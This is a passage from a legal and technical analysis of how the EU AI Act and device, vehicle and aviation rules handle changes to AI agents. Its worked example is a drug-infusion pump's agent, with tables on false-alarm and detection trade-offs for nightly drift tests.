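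A change that the initial assessment covered is not a substantial modification. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice because a broad one costs more at the start but saves reassessments later. The Act doesn't specify how broad the assessment can be. If a maker reserved the right to switch to "any later model that passes our tests", the notified body would be approving an unknown model, as FDA would be if it accepted a change control plan with the same wording.

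Under Article 43(4), a system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new approval for changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The provider therefore has to specify in advance both what may change and how well the system must work afterwards. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the training recipe, since tests of one version don't establish the accuracy of the next. Estimating this accuracy requires retraining and testing the model many times. If the provider retrains a model ten times and all ten versions pass, up to 26% of future versions could still fail, at 95% confidence, so the provider would still have to test each one before release.

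It is harder to tell when a change "affects" compliance. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a language model that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The paper leaves open, as a legal question, whether even a drop of that size requires a new assessment, because Article 3(23) sets no numeric threshold.

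CERRE wants official guidance to list the kinds of change that matter, such as retraining the model, adding tools, replacing safeguards or reorganising human oversight. It also suggests giving examples of changes that count and changes that don't, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. But a list based on technique could be easy to get around. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies using a high-risk system may adjust its prompts instead of its weights, so they can argue the modification was not substantial even if the effect is the same. CERRE also proposes performance thresholds, which would catch both kinds of adjustment.

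The Commission has not yet settled which changes need a new approval. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

A hospital can also trigger the rule if its IT department makes a substantial modification to the pump's agent. Article 25 then makes the hospital the provider of the modified system, and the original maker must help it with documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But as CERRE points out, the Act doesn't appear to require the hospital to tell the maker about the change. The maker could keep sending updates to an agent with a tool the maker has never tested, so the sales contract should require the hospital to notify the maker.

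### Duties while the agent is in use

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the pump's agent proposes a rate 1% above the usual one, the nurse accepts it because the difference is tiny, and the agent records that this ward accepts such rates. If each new proposal is 1% above the last, the 50th will be 64% above the usual rate, although no single increase looked wrong. The prescribed maximum limits the damage. The maker could also prevent the loop by keeping the agent's past proposals out of its memory.

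Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that the system still complies. The monitoring plan belongs in the technical documentation. Under the original Act, a binding template for this plan was due by February 2026, but the text marked up by Osborne Clarke shows that the Omnibus replaced it with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. If the guidance arrives on that date, the pump's maker will have eleven months to use it before its duties start. The maker can add the AI elements to the monitoring that medical device law already requires.

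Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's software gives each surgical patient a risk score, and another vendor's ward monitor uses that score to set how readily it sounds an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates the score under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward monitor has not changed, but it now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may miss more patients who are deteriorating. It is not clear that either product needs a new assessment. If the pump's agent used the same score, the pump's maker should record the score's version along with the agent's.

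Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The pump's maker would report an overdose under device law instead. Article 73 also prohibits the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause before it has informed the authorities. Restarting an agent might erase the note that led to the error, so the maker should copy the memory, logs and model version first, whichever law applies.

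These articles do not apply to high-risk agents in cars and aircraft, which are in Section B of Annex I.

### Minor and major changes to aircraft

Aviation law classifies a change by its effect on the aircraft. The UK CAA's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate*, which shares its wording with the EU rule, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness or the environment. All other changes are major.

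Both minor and major changes need approval, and the classification affects who can give it. According to EASA guidance, approved design organisations (companies whose procedures the authority has accepted) may classify changes and approve minor ones themselves. Major changes normally need the authority's approval. If a change is so extensive that the authority has to investigate almost the whole design again, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

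Planning a change in advance therefore doesn't exempt it, although it can under the AI Act. Replacing the foundation model in the cockpit aid that suggests diversions would be hard to call a minor change if the new model ranked airports differently, because that alters the aid's operational characteristics. The change would be easier to call minor if the new model made the same suggestions as the old one in every recorded case, provided that the records covered enough emergencies.

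### Three changes under four sets of rules

In the table, the pump is assessed under the AI Act and an FDA change plan, the car's lane-change agent under UN Regulation 156, and the diversion aid under aviation law.

| Event | AI Act | UN Regulation 156 | FDA change plan | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the foundation model | New assessment if the first one did not plan for it and it affects compliance or purpose | In the car: assess it as an update and notify the authority if it affects the approval. On a server: no clear answer | Permitted if the plan describes it and the new model passes; otherwise FDA's ordinary rules on changes | Approval as a minor or, more likely, major change. On a server: no clear answer |
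| The maker adds a tool | Same test; a tool that gives the agent a new purpose needs a new assessment unless planned | An update; extension or new approval if it alters approved characteristics | Permitted if the plan lists the tool and it passes its tests; otherwise the ordinary rules | Minor or major, depending on its effect |
| Memory alters the agent's conduct | No clear answer on when notes become a change to the system | Probably not an update, so no duty to assess it | No clear answer; the plan assumes that the maker decides on each change | No clear answer; EASA does not accept learning in service |

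*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that FDA's guidance recommends that a manufacturer record a change that fails its tests and not implement it. This is a problem for makers that rent their model. If the supplier has already switched every customer to the new model, the pump's maker can follow that advice only by switching the agent off.

The result for the second event depends on the tool. A tool that reads a patient's kidney tests serves the pump's existing purpose, but it can still affect compliance because the agent may misread a result and propose the wrong dose. A tool that orders the next bag of the drug from the pharmacy gives the agent a new purpose. The maker can save work by having the notified body assess tools the maker expects to need later. If the first assessment covered twelve tools and the agent launched with eight, switching on the ninth would be a planned change.

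Of the ways an agent can change, accumulating memory fits the AI Act worst. Nannini and colleagues classify a gradual shift caused by stored notes as "emergent" drift and compare it with the Blue Guide's test for a substantially modified product. A product meets that test only if an update alters its functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or the risk increases, and somebody supplies the product or puts it into service again. Notes that accumulate over months do not meet the test, because they are not an update and nobody supplies the pump a second time.

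The AI Act removes the last of these difficulties, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the current user just keeps using the modified system. It is still unclear which of the agent's hundreds of notes made it a different system from the one assessed. The Act also doesn't define "continue to learn", so a maker can't be sure that the rule on learning systems covers an agent whose weights never change. The maker should describe in advance what the memory may hold and how far it may alter the agent's proposals, which would support its case under either reading.

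### The maker's procedure

Since the law leaves so much to judgement, the pump's maker needs its own procedure for deciding which changes require a new approval, and should agree on it with the notified body before the first sale.

Deciding whether a change needs a new approval starts with a baseline, which the maker records on the day of the assessment. It covers the model version, the instructions, every tool and its version, the safeguard's settings, the memory's contents and the test results. Nannini and colleagues recommend repeating such snapshots at set intervals. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions a provider should be able to answer about each later change, including when it was made, who was responsible, why they made it and whether it was substantial. The questions concern hiring software, but the Act requires the same kind of file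 for a pump. Providers must keep that file for ten years, but they have to keep automatic logs for only six months unless the intended purpose or another law calls for longer. Six months of logs would not be enough to trace notes that built up in the memory over a year.

The contract with the model's supplier should name an exact version and require notice, for example six months, before the supplier replaces it. It should also require the supplier to keep the old version available for some time after a switch, since the maker can't roll back to a deleted model. These terms belong in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. No supplier will maintain one version forever, so the maker also needs a deadline for testing a successor.

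Limits on behaviour come next. The outer limit is the performance that the notified body assessed, and an agent that crosses it may no longer comply. An inner limit gives earlier warning. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives a reason to watch changes within the outer limit too. Users learn over time when to trust a system, and a legal update can make that knowledge wrong. For example, a nurse who has found the agent cautious with elderly patients may check its proposals for them less carefully, even after an update has made it less cautious. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change only when it passes a threshold that matters for their work, because notices about every update would overwhelm them.

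The maker then repeats a fixed set of tests on a copy of the agent, so that notes about the tests don't end up in the real agent's memory. Using the same tests makes results comparable from night to night. The tests can't reveal hazards that nobody included, so the maker should also review a sample of real proposals.

The maker should decide beforehand how it will respond to each result. If a new model version caused the problem, the maker restores the old one, and if notes caused it, the maker erases them. If neither fix works, the maker disables the agent and leaves the nurses to set the rates, or withdraws the product if the pump itself is unsafe.

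Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, the hospitals. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate and tell the market surveillance authority and the notified body. The procedure should name the person who makes that decision at night or on a weekend.

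### Setting a trigger

Suppose the assessment found that the pump's agent makes one unsafe proposal in 1,000 runs, and the notified body accepted this because separate software blocks such proposals. The maker repeats 3,000 test runs every night. An unchanged agent will make three unsafe proposals a night on average, but chance alone will sometimes produce six or seven. If the runs are independent, the maker can calculate how often each possible trigger would raise a false alarm and how quickly it would detect a real change:

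| Unsafe proposals that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year | Average nights to detect a doubled rate | Average nights to detect a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 12 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 or more | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 or more | 1.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 or more | 0.4 | 12 | 2.4 |

With a trigger of seven, the maker would roll back a healthy agent every month, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A trigger of ten produces a false alarm only every two and a half years, but the maker would need 12 nights to detect that the agent had become twice as dangerous.

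The maker can detect a doubled rate sooner with a two-step trigger. If a night's tests produce seven or more unsafe proposals, it immediately does another 3,000 runs, and rolls back only if the second batch also reaches seven. The chance of two such batches from an unchanged agent is 3.4% of 3.4%, or about 0.1% a night, which again gives 0.4 false rollbacks a year. This method detects a doubled rate in 6.5 nights on average instead of 12, and requires an extra batch about once a month. If 5,000 pumps each receive 50 proposals a day, a doubled rate means 250 additional unsafe proposals a day. The two-step trigger would cut the additional unsafe proposals before detection from about 3,000 to about 1,600, all of which the separate software would have to block.

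These figures depend on the maker knowing the baseline accurately. If the agent's true rate at assessment was 1.2 in 1,000 instead of 1.0, false rollbacks would rise from 0.4 to about 2 a year. The maker would need about 100,000 runs to measure the baseline to within 20%.

The nightly test would also miss drift in a few wards. Suppose notes have made the agent ten times as likely to make an unsafe proposal on 50 of the 5,000 pumps. If the maker tests copies with memories taken at random from the whole fleet, the expected number of unsafe proposals rises only from 3 to 3.27 a night. The maker needs a different trigger for memory. It could give each pump's agent the same patient data twice, once with its notes and once without, and erase the notes if the two proposals differ by more than an agreed amount. This would identify the pump that has drifted without relying on a fleet average.

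### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if it drifts in ways that can't be traced. A provider has to show that its system stays within the limits that the assessment covered. Without versioned records, the provider can't tell whether a substantial modification has happened, and can't meet the duties on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

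The argument was presented in April 2026 as the current legal position, but the duties won't bind the pump's maker until August 2028. The reasoning is sound for an agent with free-text memory, no snapshots and a supplier that changes the model without notice. A notified body that certified such an agent could not know how long its certificate stayed accurate.

The argument is weaker if "untraceable" means only that nobody can explain the drift. Article 72 requires data that let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies. The nightly test can show that unsafe proposals have doubled without showing why, and the maker can roll back before finding the cause. Traceability also depends partly on design. The maker can erase the memory after each patient, pin the model and log every tool call. Nannini and colleagues themselves describe versioned snapshots and drift thresholds as the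 minimum for compliance. In effect, their conclusion rules out only some agent designs.

Their case is strongest for groups of agents that work together. They cite research that found such groups degrade measurably but not at a steady rate, so a month with little degradation is weak evidence about the next one. They add that no published evaluation tools can yet demonstrate compliance for drift in these systems.

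One approach is to limit in advance what can change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests this on credit-assessment agents. The agent can change only its harness (the instructions and settings around a fixed model), and each change must pass a measured test before it takes effect. The paper links this design to Article 43(4)'s rule on changes determined in advance. The range of possible changes was small, and the harness text never exceeded 253 characters.

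The pump's memory could work the same way. It might replace free text with four settings, such as how often to remind the nurse, each with five permitted values. That makes 625 combinations, and the maker could feasibly simulate 3,000 runs of each, or about 1.9 million in total. Free-text notes could not be tested exhaustively because nobody could list them all. The agent would be less useful, since it could remember only the kinds of things its designers had thought of, but that seems acceptable for a device that controls drug doses. Limiting the memory would not address a supplier's new model or a different group of patients, so the maker would still need the contract and the nightly tests.

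Another possible reply is continuous certification, in which a certificate would remain valid only while live data stayed within agreed limits. The AI Act already has parts of this. A notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, and must reassess the system before extending the certificate. But the Act has no procedure that ties a certificate's validity to live monitoring data.

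Continuous certification would shorten the time a certificate is wrong and catch changes nobody planned. It would be poor at detecting failures too rare to appear in the data, and the data would come from the maker, which has a reason to present them favourably. False alarms would also have worse consequences than they do inside a company. If a notified body supervised 50 agents and used the two-step trigger to suspend certificates, it would suspend about 20 a year by mistake. An alarm should therefore lead first to a rollback and an investigation, with suspension only if the maker can't bring the agent back within its limits. Hospitals would also have to be ready for a suspension, with pumps that work without the agent and nurses who still know how to set the rates.
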